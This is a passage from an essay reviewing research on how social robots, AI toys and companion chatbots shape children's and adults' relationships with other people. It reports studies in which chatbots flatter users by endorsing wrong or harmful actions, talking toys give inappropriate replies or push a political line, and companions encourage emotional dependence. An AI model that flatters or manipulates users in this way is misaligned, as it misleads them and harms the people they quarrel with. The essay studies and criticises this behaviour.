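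Children also apply some of their rules about people to robots. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025), children aged 8 to 10 played a game with LEGO bricks. A player could keep three bricks or risk them. If both players took the risk, each ended up with five, but a player who took it alone got nothing. Each child first watched the robot play with another child, who had secret instructions to cooperate. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its bricks. The analysis included 116 of the 131 children.

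Neto and colleagues interpret this as indirect reciprocity, in which people treat someone according to how that person has treated others. But the choice may have had little to do with kindness. If a child thinks the robot will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating gets her 5*p* bricks on average, while keeping her bricks gets her three for certain. Cooperating therefore gets her more bricks on average only if *p* is above 60%, and a girl who has just watched the robot keep its bricks has good reason to think *p* is lower.

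In these studies, children applied ideas about people to robots. The results suggest that children don't simply confuse the two, which gives some support to the view that they keep machines and people apart. But the experiments didn't test whether habits carry over from machines to people, because none of them looked at how the children treated other people afterwards.

### Giving in to robots and copying them

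A robot can change what a child does while the robot is in the room. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s test, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. According to Gizmodo, the researchers first tested 60 adults, who answered alone, with three human peers or with three small humanoid robots. In two out of three trials, the peers all gave the same wrong answer. The adults often went along with the people but not with the robots.

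Children aged 7 to 9 sometimes went along with the robots but mostly relied on their own judgment. They got 87% of answers right alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The children never took the test with human peers, so we can't tell whether robots sway them more or less than other children would. The experiment also doesn't show whether they believed the robots or just didn't want to stand out.

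Vollmer and colleagues saw both an opportunity and a danger in this result. A boy who gives in to three robots about the length of a line might also give in if they told him to let Maya have the truck or to leave her out of the game.

*Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021) provides the best evidence that children copy a machine's generosity. Each of 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot in four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the child and the robot could give away stickers. Children whose robot was generous gave away more stickers than children whose robot gave little. In the first round, but not in later ones, the generous robot also made children more likely to give any stickers at all. Its effect on how many stickers they gave was clearest in the last round.

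Those children also came to think that sharing is more common among other children. This is a kind of transfer, since they drew a conclusion about children from watching a machine. It might also help the habit last, because people tend to do what they think others do.

But there was no group without a robot, so the generous robot may have made children more giving or the stingy one may have made them less so. The robot was also still there when the children decided, and the experiment took place in one session. A child who gives away stickers a few minutes after seeing a robot do it has copied an act, but her character may not have changed. Borenstein and Arkin's sharing robot needs to have a larger effect, one that lasts until the boy is alone with Maya.

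It might matter whether a child knows she is copying a machine. The CHILDROBOT project found that telling children a robot is a machine can reduce their trust in it and their sense of friendship with it, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Peter, who worked on the project, suggests that robots could tell children this themselves. This would answer part of the complaint about deception. It could also make a kind robot less persuasive, but nobody seems to have tested this.

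### A rude word for a slow robot

Many parents worry that children who bark orders at a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa will start barking orders at their families. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested a similar kind of carryover with 22 children aged 5 to 10. They taught the children to say "bungo" to speed up a talking character on a screen whenever it spoke too slowly. Then a parent and a researcher the child didn't know each talked to the child and deliberately slowed down.

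The children quickly learned to say "bungo", and most of them used it on their parents. According to the University of Washington (2021), it became an inside joke about acting like a robot. But many waited patiently for the researcher, a stranger to them, to finish the sentence. The Loh Down on Science, a radio programme, reports that 18% of the children, or four, said "bungo" to the researcher.

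This is the most direct test of transfer among the earlier studies, and its result is mixed. The children did carry the machine's routine over to people, but they chose which people and changed what it meant. A boy who can tell that his mother will laugh and a stranger won't still has his manners. But he is also more likely to take his bad habits out on his sister than on a stranger, and the experiment didn't test this because it included no sisters.

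Children can also treat a made-up word as a game, and these children had only just learnt it. Years of getting instant answers might affect a child's patience without teaching her any new words. GeekWire reported that Hiniker herself accepted that voice assistants might influence children in subtle ways.

### Toys built on language models

The robots in these experiments followed scripts or were controlled by a person. Toys built on language models generate their replies, so a researcher can't know beforehand what a child will hear. Most of the research on these toys so far consists of watching children play.

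Researchers filmed 14 children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* calls this the first systematic study of AI toys and the under-fives. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* says the children were aged 3 to 5 and the toy contained a chatbot developed by OpenAI. The findings came out in March 2026.

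Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. When one five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and replied that it was a happy little bot and wanted to keep the fun going. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and it worked poorly when several people were playing together.

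If children copy machines, a toy like this sets a poor example of how to treat somebody who is sad, but the observations don't show that any child copied it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that the hugs and kisses might just reflect the children's imagination. Filming a few children closely is a good way to find unexpected problems, such as the reply about guidelines. However, the study had no comparison group or later visit, so it can't show how the toy affected the children.

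For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave eight older children, aged 6 to 11, three of Curio's toys, including Gabbo, in two sessions in October 2025. At first the children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out whether each was more like a friend, a companion or someone in charge. When the toys misunderstood them or gave odd replies, the children kept playing but tested and provoked the toys, and the play became increasingly hostile.

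Children mistreated robots long before language models. Dangol and colleagues cite work by Nomura and others, who watched children hit and insult a humanoid robot in public, often to see what it would do. Pretend fights and broken toys are a normal part of play, so this behavior may not be practice for cruelty. To test whether it is, researchers would have to observe how the same children treated each other over the following weeks.

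These faults also make it harder to assess the fear that children will learn to expect compliance. The friction argument depends on a companion that always understands and goes along, but the children in London became frustrated because Gabbo often did neither. We can therefore learn little from their behaviour about how children would respond to a toy that works well, which companies may soon be selling. Repeating yourself to a faulty toy is probably not useful friction either, since it teaches a child nothing about what another person wants.

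Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* reports tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in which no children took part. The testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27% of the replies inappropriate, for example because they involved self-harm, drugs or unsafe role-play. The toys handled openly prejudiced questions better, often replying with something like "Let's be kind to everyone". The testers raised dangerous subjects on purpose, so a child talking about dinosaurs would presumably hear inappropriate replies less often.

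Such tests can show what a toy is capable of saying and how its maker tries to keep children attached. Common Sense Media found toys that remembered earlier conversations, often used the child's name and presented themselves as always available, while some limited free use to 30 hours a month. It advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and urges caution up to age 12. It also warns that children who get used to an agreeable companion may find real friends disappointing. That prediction may be right, but testing toys without children can't confirm it.

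Designing a toy may show more of what children want from one. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children set up and tried out their own AI characters on a website called ToyTalk. The researchers could see what the children designed, tested and repaired, but acknowledge that short workshops can't show how a relationship develops over longer use. The characters were also on a screen, so children couldn't hug them or put them to bed as they could a physical toy.

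### Lonely teenagers and their companions

Most of the evidence about teenagers comes from surveys and what they write online. In surveys, lonely children are more likely to take their feelings to a chatbot first, but a survey taken at one time can't show why. A 14-year-old who has no friends at her new school might turn to a companion because she is lonely. Another girl might stop answering her friends' messages because she talks to a companion every night, and become lonely by spring. Both would give the same answers in a survey in May. Depression might cause both a third girl's loneliness and her late nights with a chatbot, with neither of those causing the other.

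Asking the same teenagers about their loneliness and use several times a year would help. If loneliness in January predicted more use in June, but use in January didn't predict more loneliness in June, the first girl's story would look more common. That still wouldn't be conclusive, because depression could cause both.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17. Some described using a companion to rehearse relationships with people, while others said it replaced people or disrupted their schoolwork and social lives. Many posts described guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even though the teenager knew it was artificial, which suggests that this knowledge may not be enough to keep teenagers safe.

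Practising a conversation with a chatbot can help a child have it with a person, or it can take the place of that conversation. A shy boy might practise an apology on a chatbot and then make it to his friend, or he might feel better after the practice and never ring his friend. The posts show that teenagers report both kinds of use, but not which is more common.

A percentage calculated from these posts would mean very little, partly because of how Namvarpour and colleagues chose them. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users were less likely to be included. They also didn't know anyone's age, which a language model guessed from clues such as mentions of exams and parents. The posts can still suggest what to measure in a proper sample.

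Some of the clearest signs that AI can change how children deal with each other come from classrooms. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18, published from 2019 to 2026. In some, children began asking AI questions they would have asked their classmates, and went quiet when others used an AI's answer to dismiss what they had said. Students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion. These are examples of displacement, which can happen even if children carry no habits over from the machine.

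The review also found that researchers have proposed safeguards against most of the risks but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured whether the software worked, not whether it protected anyone. Saha and colleagues searched computing and security publications, so they would have missed work in psychology journals such as the one that published the Robovie study. Their review is therefore more useful for identifying gaps in engineering than for learning what is known about children.

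### The studies nobody has done

This research suggests that children copy robots and give in to them in the short term, but also adapt what they learn from machines to the person they are with. There is no good evidence yet on whether talking toys make children kinder or more demanding towards people.

There seem to be no long-term studies, for any age from toddlers to 17-year-olds, of how children who use AI companions treat people. We don't know whether children who live with an AI companion for a year or more differ afterwards in how they share, comfort others, apologise, cope with refusal or keep friends. The gap is most serious for children under 6, because they are still learning what a friend is and companies already market toys to them as friends. Researchers can follow children over time. Kühne, Peter and colleagues, in *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop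 Over Time?*, measured at six points how far children attributed human qualities to a robot. Shah and Murphy-Reuter want funders to pay for long-term studies of children's relationships with AI.

A trial could fill much of the gap for 4- and 5-year-olds. Researchers would recruit families who had already decided to buy an AI toy, so that no child got one because of the study, and randomly give each family one of three bears that looked the same:

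- a plain stuffed bear, with the talking version to follow at the end if the parents still wanted it
- a bear with an agreeable chatbot, like those now on sale
- a bear whose chatbot sends the child back to people ("Ask Maya"), gives reasons for sharing and prompts less as the child needs it less

The children would keep their bears for a year. At the start, and again at six months, one year and two years, each child would play with an unfamiliar child without the bear present. Observers who didn't know which bear each child had would record whether the child shared, how he responded when the other child refused him, and whether he tried to make up after a quarrel. Teachers, who also wouldn't know, would rate how the children treated their classmates. Parents would keep a diary of whom their child played with and for how long, to help separate displacement from transfer.

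The three predictions would then differ. If children copy a machine's kindness, those with the third bear should share more than those with the plain one. If they learn to expect compliance, those with the agreeable bear should cope worse with refusal. If they keep their habits with machines separate from those with people, they may order the bear around all year and still treat other children as the plain bear's owners do.

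Such a trial would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. A small but worthwhile effect might put the average child in one group ahead of about 58% of the children in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 390 children in each group, or roughly 1,500 families in all to allow for a fifth dropping out. With 61 children split about equally into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect more than three times as large.

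The toy's maker would also have to leave the software unchanged for a year, or the bears' behavior would change during the trial. An ethics committee might object to the talking bears, since Common Sense Media advises against them at this age. It could reasonably require strict limits on what the bears say, a ban on pleading when the child stops playing, and an independent panel with the power to end the trial early. Starting with six-year-olds would be safer, but it would leave the most serious gap in the evidence unfilled.

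Randomly giving companions to lonely 14-year-olds would be harder to defend. Researchers could instead ask teenagers who already use one, and whose parents agree, to take a month's break. Half of them, chosen at random, would start straight away and the rest a month later. Economists have run similar trials by paying adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. If teenagers on the break saw more of their friends and felt less lonely, the companions had probably been replacing time with people. If they just felt lonelier, the companions had probably been helping. Teenagers who depend heavily on a companion shouldn't take part, because losing it suddenly could hurt them. They would need a separate study in which they cut down gradually with a counsellor's help.

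## Whether AI companions and advisers help or harm adults' relationships

Researchers have far fewer worries about asking adults to talk to a flattering chatbot than about asking lonely 14-year-olds, so the experiments on adults are larger and closer to real life than those on children. The best of them are about advice. For instance, Mark might ask a chatbot whether his joke about Julie was that bad, and the answer could affect whether he apologises.

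### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the answers of 11 language models with those of people. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and others from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On average, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues used three sets of questions:

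- 3,027 everyday requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the author in 51% of them.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

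The 48% seems to mean percentage points, because Cheng and colleagues label each model with its difference from 39%. On that reading, the average model endorsed about 87% of users' actions, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give about 58%. The rates leave out answers that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model seems to have taken a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so someone asking for everyday advice would get outright approval much less often than the rates suggest.

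The approval can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply was that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Such wording is harder to argue with than a friend saying "you did nothing wrong".

### An eight-turn chat about a real quarrel

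Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot in an eight-turn live conversation. The chatbot either treated the person's behaviour as justified or disapproved of it. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

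On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point (about 25%) more in the right and were about half a point (about 10%) less willing to repair the relationship.

The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a quarrel that Reddit users had judged against them, then read a single reply.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make repairs |
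|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The effects may be smaller for real quarrels because people already have a view of the quarrel and know the other person. If so, the last row is the best guide to what would happen to Mark.

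Neither a warm tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted the writer less when told it was an AI rather than a human, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Across the experiments, people also rated the answers of the chatbot that flattered them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. This supports the idea that tuning chatbots on users' ratings encourages sycophancy.

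The effect may occur because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person saw things, which is what parents point out to a child in Hoffman's induction.

### What the comparison leaves open

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, and people often fail to do what they intend. They came closest to measuring behaviour when they had participants write a letter to the other person. In the letter, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The difference is large, but writing a letter for a researcher is easier than calling someone who is angry with you.

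The experiments had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral answers as approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much came from criticism making them sorry. Most of Mark's friends would probably be less flattering than one chatbot and less critical than the other.

A lower willingness to apologise isn't always bad, either. In the imagined quarrels, outsiders had agreed that the person was in the wrong, but in the real ones nobody knew who was at fault. A woman whose boyfriend blames her for everything may need to hear that she has nothing to apologise for, but a sycophantic chatbot would tell her boyfriend the same thing.

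Science, which published the study, also published two replies. *In defense of social friction* (2026), by Anat Perry, a social psychologist in Jerusalem, supported the study's conclusions. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that the experiments had established cause and effect but raised questions about method and interpretation. In a published response, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single group of people is the perfect comparison for a chatbot, because people use it as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had compared it with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, since many users see AI as an objective outsider. Anna's best friend might side with her more often than a stranger would, or might be franker because she has to live with the consequences. Cheng and colleagues say this is still an open question.

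Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the models people use in late 2026, so the 49% figure could already be out of date. The finding about the effect on people will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how people respond to flattery, whichever model produces it.

### Three weeks of advice

A larger set of experiments addressed two of these limits, the single session and the lack of a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. Participants in three of the groups had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks. The AI supported their views in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. The fourth group had no AI. The conversations were about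 personal decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

People who used the supportive AI became less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, with the average person in the neutral group more satisfied than about 58% of the supportive group. The supportive group also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, but they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

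The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, but they differed in how this compared with feeling understood by the AI. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. In the supportive group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this seemed to account for much of their lower satisfaction. A husband could therefore come to seem a poor listener compared with an AI, even if he listens as well as he always has.

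A shorter experiment with 592 people found effects in the same direction. After a single conversation with the supportive AI, people expected to need more effort to make a chosen friend, relative or partner understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were weaker when the chosen person was a romantic partner.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the supportive AI might also turn people against whoever they had quarrelled with. In a test with 1,099 people, it didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less, compared with a neutral AI. This makes it more plausible that the critical chatbot produced part of the effect in Cheng's experiments. The finding doesn't refute those experiments, because people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

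The fall in satisfaction also needs confirmation. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the study compared people who used the supportive AI with people who used a neutral one, so we can't tell whether the supportive AI left people worse off than no AI. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm, and they used the same 2024 version of GPT-4o for every group. On the other hand, the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot that remembered a user's sister, job and past quarrels might make her feel even more understood.

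Giving people a choice of chatbots may not help much. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the supportive one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Warning labels

If people choose sycophantic chatbots, companies could at least warn them about the sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot in an eight-turn chat. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout.

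A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A second banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both longer warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and feel less inclined to return to it. Neither reliably made them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair their relationships.

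The researchers decided beforehand to treat an effect as too small to matter if it was clearly below 0.15 standard deviations. Most of their results don't quite meet this test. The warning about agreement, for example, might have increased people's willingness to make repairs by as much as 0.17 standard deviations. It would be safer to say that the warnings had little or no effect than that they had none.

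None of the warnings changed how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared for them, which may be why the warnings failed. Mark could know that a chatbot flatters everyone and still come away feeling that his joke was harmless. Ibrahim and Cheng's team suggests changing the models instead, so that they ask questions or present several points of view.

### Companions and loneliness

Defenders of AI companions can cite experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. Watching videos didn't reduce loneliness. The relief recurred over a week of use and depended largely on whether people felt heard.

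Feeling less lonely after a chat with an AI is a real benefit, especially late at night, but it is weak evidence about what happens to someone's friendships over a year.

The largest trial of extended chatbot use, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 each a day. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended.

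Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. This suggests that people could become dependent on a chatbot even if they use it mostly for work and rarely confide in it.

People who used the chatbot more each day, whatever they talked about, were lonelier and more dependent and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants decided how much to talk beyond what the study required, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

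Another trial did include people without one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

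This is reassuring about ordinary people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to. However, the trial had only 183 participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as the fall in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. It could therefore have missed a fall as large as theirs, or an equally large benefit.

People who already use companions may respond differently. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 of them and then had 110 talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their view of it had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. People attached to one chatbot may therefore be quick to see another in the same way, which would matter to anyone like Butterworth whose companion changes or disappears. But the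 study measured people's bonds with machines, such as how attached they felt and whether they missed the companion, so it provides little evidence about their relationships with other people.

### What young adults say they learned

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people aged 18 to 26 described their romantic relationships with AI companions. They appear to be the same people whose break-ups Chen and Hiniker described in their other paper, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

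Several said they had learnt something useful for relationships with people. One woman realised from talking to a chatbot that she should tell a boyfriend when he upset her instead of staying silent until she exploded. A man whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone else said his AI companion had encouraged him and made him "a better boyfriend for the future". Another woman called her companion "a trial run". It told her she was funnier than she thought, and she arrived at college confident enough to befriend people she might otherwise have been too shy to approach.

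The same woman had also stopped joining calls with her friends that summer so she could spend her evenings texting the companion. Her story supports both sides, because she gave up time with people for a while but, by her own account, was better company afterwards.

A 21-year-old student who had grown up in an angry family said her AI companion had taught her to notice her feelings and pause before acting on them, and that she was now more patient when others lashed out. But she also found it harder to comfort people, and thought she had lost some of her ability to validate their feelings after months of having a chatbot validate hers. The friction argument would predict this loss in someone who gets a lot of sympathy without having to give any.

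Interviewees also came to expect more of partners, sometimes for the better. Some now wanted a partner who listened. Others wanted things that no decent relationship could provide. One man wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Another used Grok as his "perfect model" and said it made people's bad qualities easier to notice. Borenstein and Arkin had asked whether people who love a robot would become less tolerant of others' failings, and the second man sounds like an example.

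One woman admitted that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that", but she didn't think it was a big problem.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by approaching people who had talked publicly about their AI relationships, so their interviews show in some detail what can happen, but not how often. People are also poor judges of their own social skills. The student who thinks she has become more patient may be right, but her friends would be better judges of that.

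### Why the results seem to clash

These studies find that companions relieve loneliness, that heavy users are lonelier, that using Replika for three weeks changes little, and that some people become more confident while others lose interest in their partners, and these findings could all be true.

Part of the explanation is time, since people may feel better after each conversation with a companion without being any less lonely a month later. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and Hafner's team, people felt good after talking to the supportive AI but gained no lasting advantage in well-being over the other groups. Of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees, seven had broken up with a companion, and five of those went back. Several said that their loneliness had returned when they stopped using the companion.

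Averages can also hide harm to heavy users. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial of 100 people, 90 become one point less lonely, and the ten who talk to their companions all day become nine points lonelier. Researchers would correctly report no average change in loneliness, but an interviewer who recruited those ten would hear about addiction. No trial has yet established that heavy use does such harm.

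Self-selection makes this hard to establish among adults, as it does among teenagers. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees turned to a chatbot after a break-up and deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Their company reduced her chatbot use, but for the woman who gave up calls with her friends, using a chatbot reduced contact with them, at least for a summer.

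The studies also make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, Ibrahim and Hafner's team compared a flattering chatbot mainly with a neutral one, and the Replika trial compared the companion with word games. A companion could be better than playing word games, worse than an honest adviser and much worse than a good friend. Whether it helps someone depends partly on which of these they would have otherwise.

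### Displacement, transfer or neither

Claims that artificial partners damage human relationships usually rest on displacement or transfer, but many of the best-known results test neither.

| Result | What it bears on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A flattering chat makes people less willing to repair a quarrel (Cheng and colleagues) | Neither | Good, but for intentions only |
| Talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a while (De Freitas) | Neither | Good for short periods |
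| People bond quickly with an unfamiliar chatbot (Hwang and colleagues) | Neither | Moderate, and only for existing users |
| People who get more support from AI are less satisfied with human company (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Transfer | Randomised, but small and exploratory |
| The same people spend no less time with others | Displacement | Randomised evidence against it, over three weeks |
| Heavy users spend less time with others (the MIT and OpenAI trial) | Displacement | Correlation only |
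| Some young adults gain social skills, and others lose interest in partners (Chen and Hiniker) | Both | Self-reports from 16 people |

Mark has taken bad advice about Julie from the chatbot, as he might have from a magazine. He hasn't carried a habit over from the chatbot to her, so Cheng's result isn't an example of transfer, though it may look like one. The harm to Julie is the same, but the remedy is different. A company could largely prevent this harm by making the chatbot less sycophantic.

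Transfer may be harder to prevent. Ibrahim and Hafner's team raises the possibility that, if people become dissatisfied with their friends because a chatbot makes them feel so well understood, an honest chatbot that was endlessly patient and remembered everything might have the same effect. A company could hardly be expected to make its chatbot a bad listener, and many lonely people would suffer if it did.

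So far there is modest evidence of transfer among adults and very little of displacement. But three weeks is a short time in which to lose touch with friends, and the people most likely to do so may not join a trial in which a researcher picks their chatbot.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the person who used the machine. Researchers didn't interview the boyfriend whose girlfriend had lost interest in talking to him, or the people on the other side of 800 real quarrels. They could recruit couples in which both partners agree to take part, give one partner either a sycophantic or a more balanced adviser for six months, and ask each partner separately how their quarrels ended. If the partner with the adviser reported apologising, the other could say whether it had felt like an apology.

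## Who may decide: parents, users, companies or the state

Even if a trial showed exactly how a chatbot affects a couple's quarrels, it wouldn't settle who should choose how the chatbot behaves. The same is true of children's toys, where people often disagree about values as well as facts.

Suppose a company sells the same talking bear to Maya's family and to the family of the boy with the truck. The boy tells his bear that nobody likes Maya, and later that trucks are for boys. He also asks it whether God is real, because Maya's family prays before meals and his doesn't. Both sets of parents want the bear to respond to the unkind remark. Maya's parents also want it to say that girls can drive trucks, while his think a toy shouldn't discuss the matter. Her parents want the bear to say that God is real, and his want it to say that he isn't.

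### Parents

Parents have the most obvious claim to decide. They know their children, will live with the results, and already choose what their children eat, read and watch. American law gives parents broad authority over their children's upbringing. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that would have required nearly all children to attend public schools.

Philosophers disagree about how far parents' authority goes. William Galston thinks that raising your children according to your deepest commitments is an essential part of living by those commitments. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend a narrower authority in *Family Values* (2014), arguing that a child needs a close relationship with an adult who loves her and is in charge of her, and that parents' rights extend only as far as this relationship and the child's own interests require. Parents may read their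 daughter bedtime stories, even if this gives her an advantage over other children, because reading together is part of being close. They may also take her to church as part of sharing their lives with her, but their own faith gives them no further right to make her a believer.

On Brighouse and Swift's view, it matters whether the father or the bear talks to the boy about God. When a father tells his son that he doesn't believe in God, he is sharing something of himself, and the boy can ask him why. If he sets the bear to say it every night, he influences his son without that closeness. The Hastings Center reports that the toymaker FoloToy offers to customise its devices with parents' voices, so the bear could say it in the father's voice while he was at work. Galston's view would presumably allow him to use the bear this way. Both views allow him to stop the bear from talking about God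 or to keep it out of the house. A parent's power to turn off a toy's comments is therefore easier to defend than a power to make the toy promote the parent's beliefs.

One family's settings also affect other people's children, since Maya hears the boy's bear whenever she visits. Her parents can't object to every opinion she hears in another house, and one remark about trucks will do her little harm. They could fairly object if his parents had set the bear to laugh along when he called her ugly. His parents have authority over him, but that gives them no right to have a machine insult his friends.

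Parents also need time and skill to use parental controls. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that parents "can't compete with the engineering" when he signed 13 child-safety laws in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Others would rather help parents than overrule them. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends better parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans and age checks.

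Strict control can backfire with teenagers. Saha and colleagues cite researchers who argue that restrictive controls undermine young people's autonomy and trust. A 15-year-old who knows that his mother reads his chats may move to an app she hasn't heard of.

### Users

The bear's user is the boy, who at four can't consent to its influence on his values. By 15 he has a fair claim to some privacy and to forming his own view about God, so his parents should have less say as he grows up.

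Under the harm principle, an adult who buys the bear for her own use can set it however she likes, but she can consent only for herself. If artificial partners change what everyone expects of a husband or a friend, people who never used one haven't agreed to that.

Still, nobody has a veto over changes in norms. When unmarried couples began to live together openly, they changed what other people's partners and parents expected, and those who disliked the change had no right to stop it. Someone who complains about a new norm has to point to a further wrong, not just to other people's different choices. For example, a company might have manipulated people into the change, or the change might leave wives with more of the housework.

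### Companies

In practice, the company has already decided what the bear says by choosing its default settings. Nobody gave the company a mandate for this. The boy's parents may have bought the bear because it was soft, without considering what it would say about gender.

Companies have the ordinary freedom to sell what people want to buy. A religious publisher could sell a bear that says grace, just as it sells children's Bibles, provided it says so on the box. This argument for letting companies decide depends on families having a real choice. In 2025 the consumer group PIRG tested four AI toys, and three ran on some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). A family that switched brands might therefore get a toy that expresses much the same views.

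A toy can also expose children to political views that their parents would not expect. The Hastings Center describes a Chinese plush toy, Miiloo, that repeated the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

Some developers publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic, and a revision in October 2025 added that they should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or foster a reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and that it should care whether people who come to it for emotional support have other sources of support.

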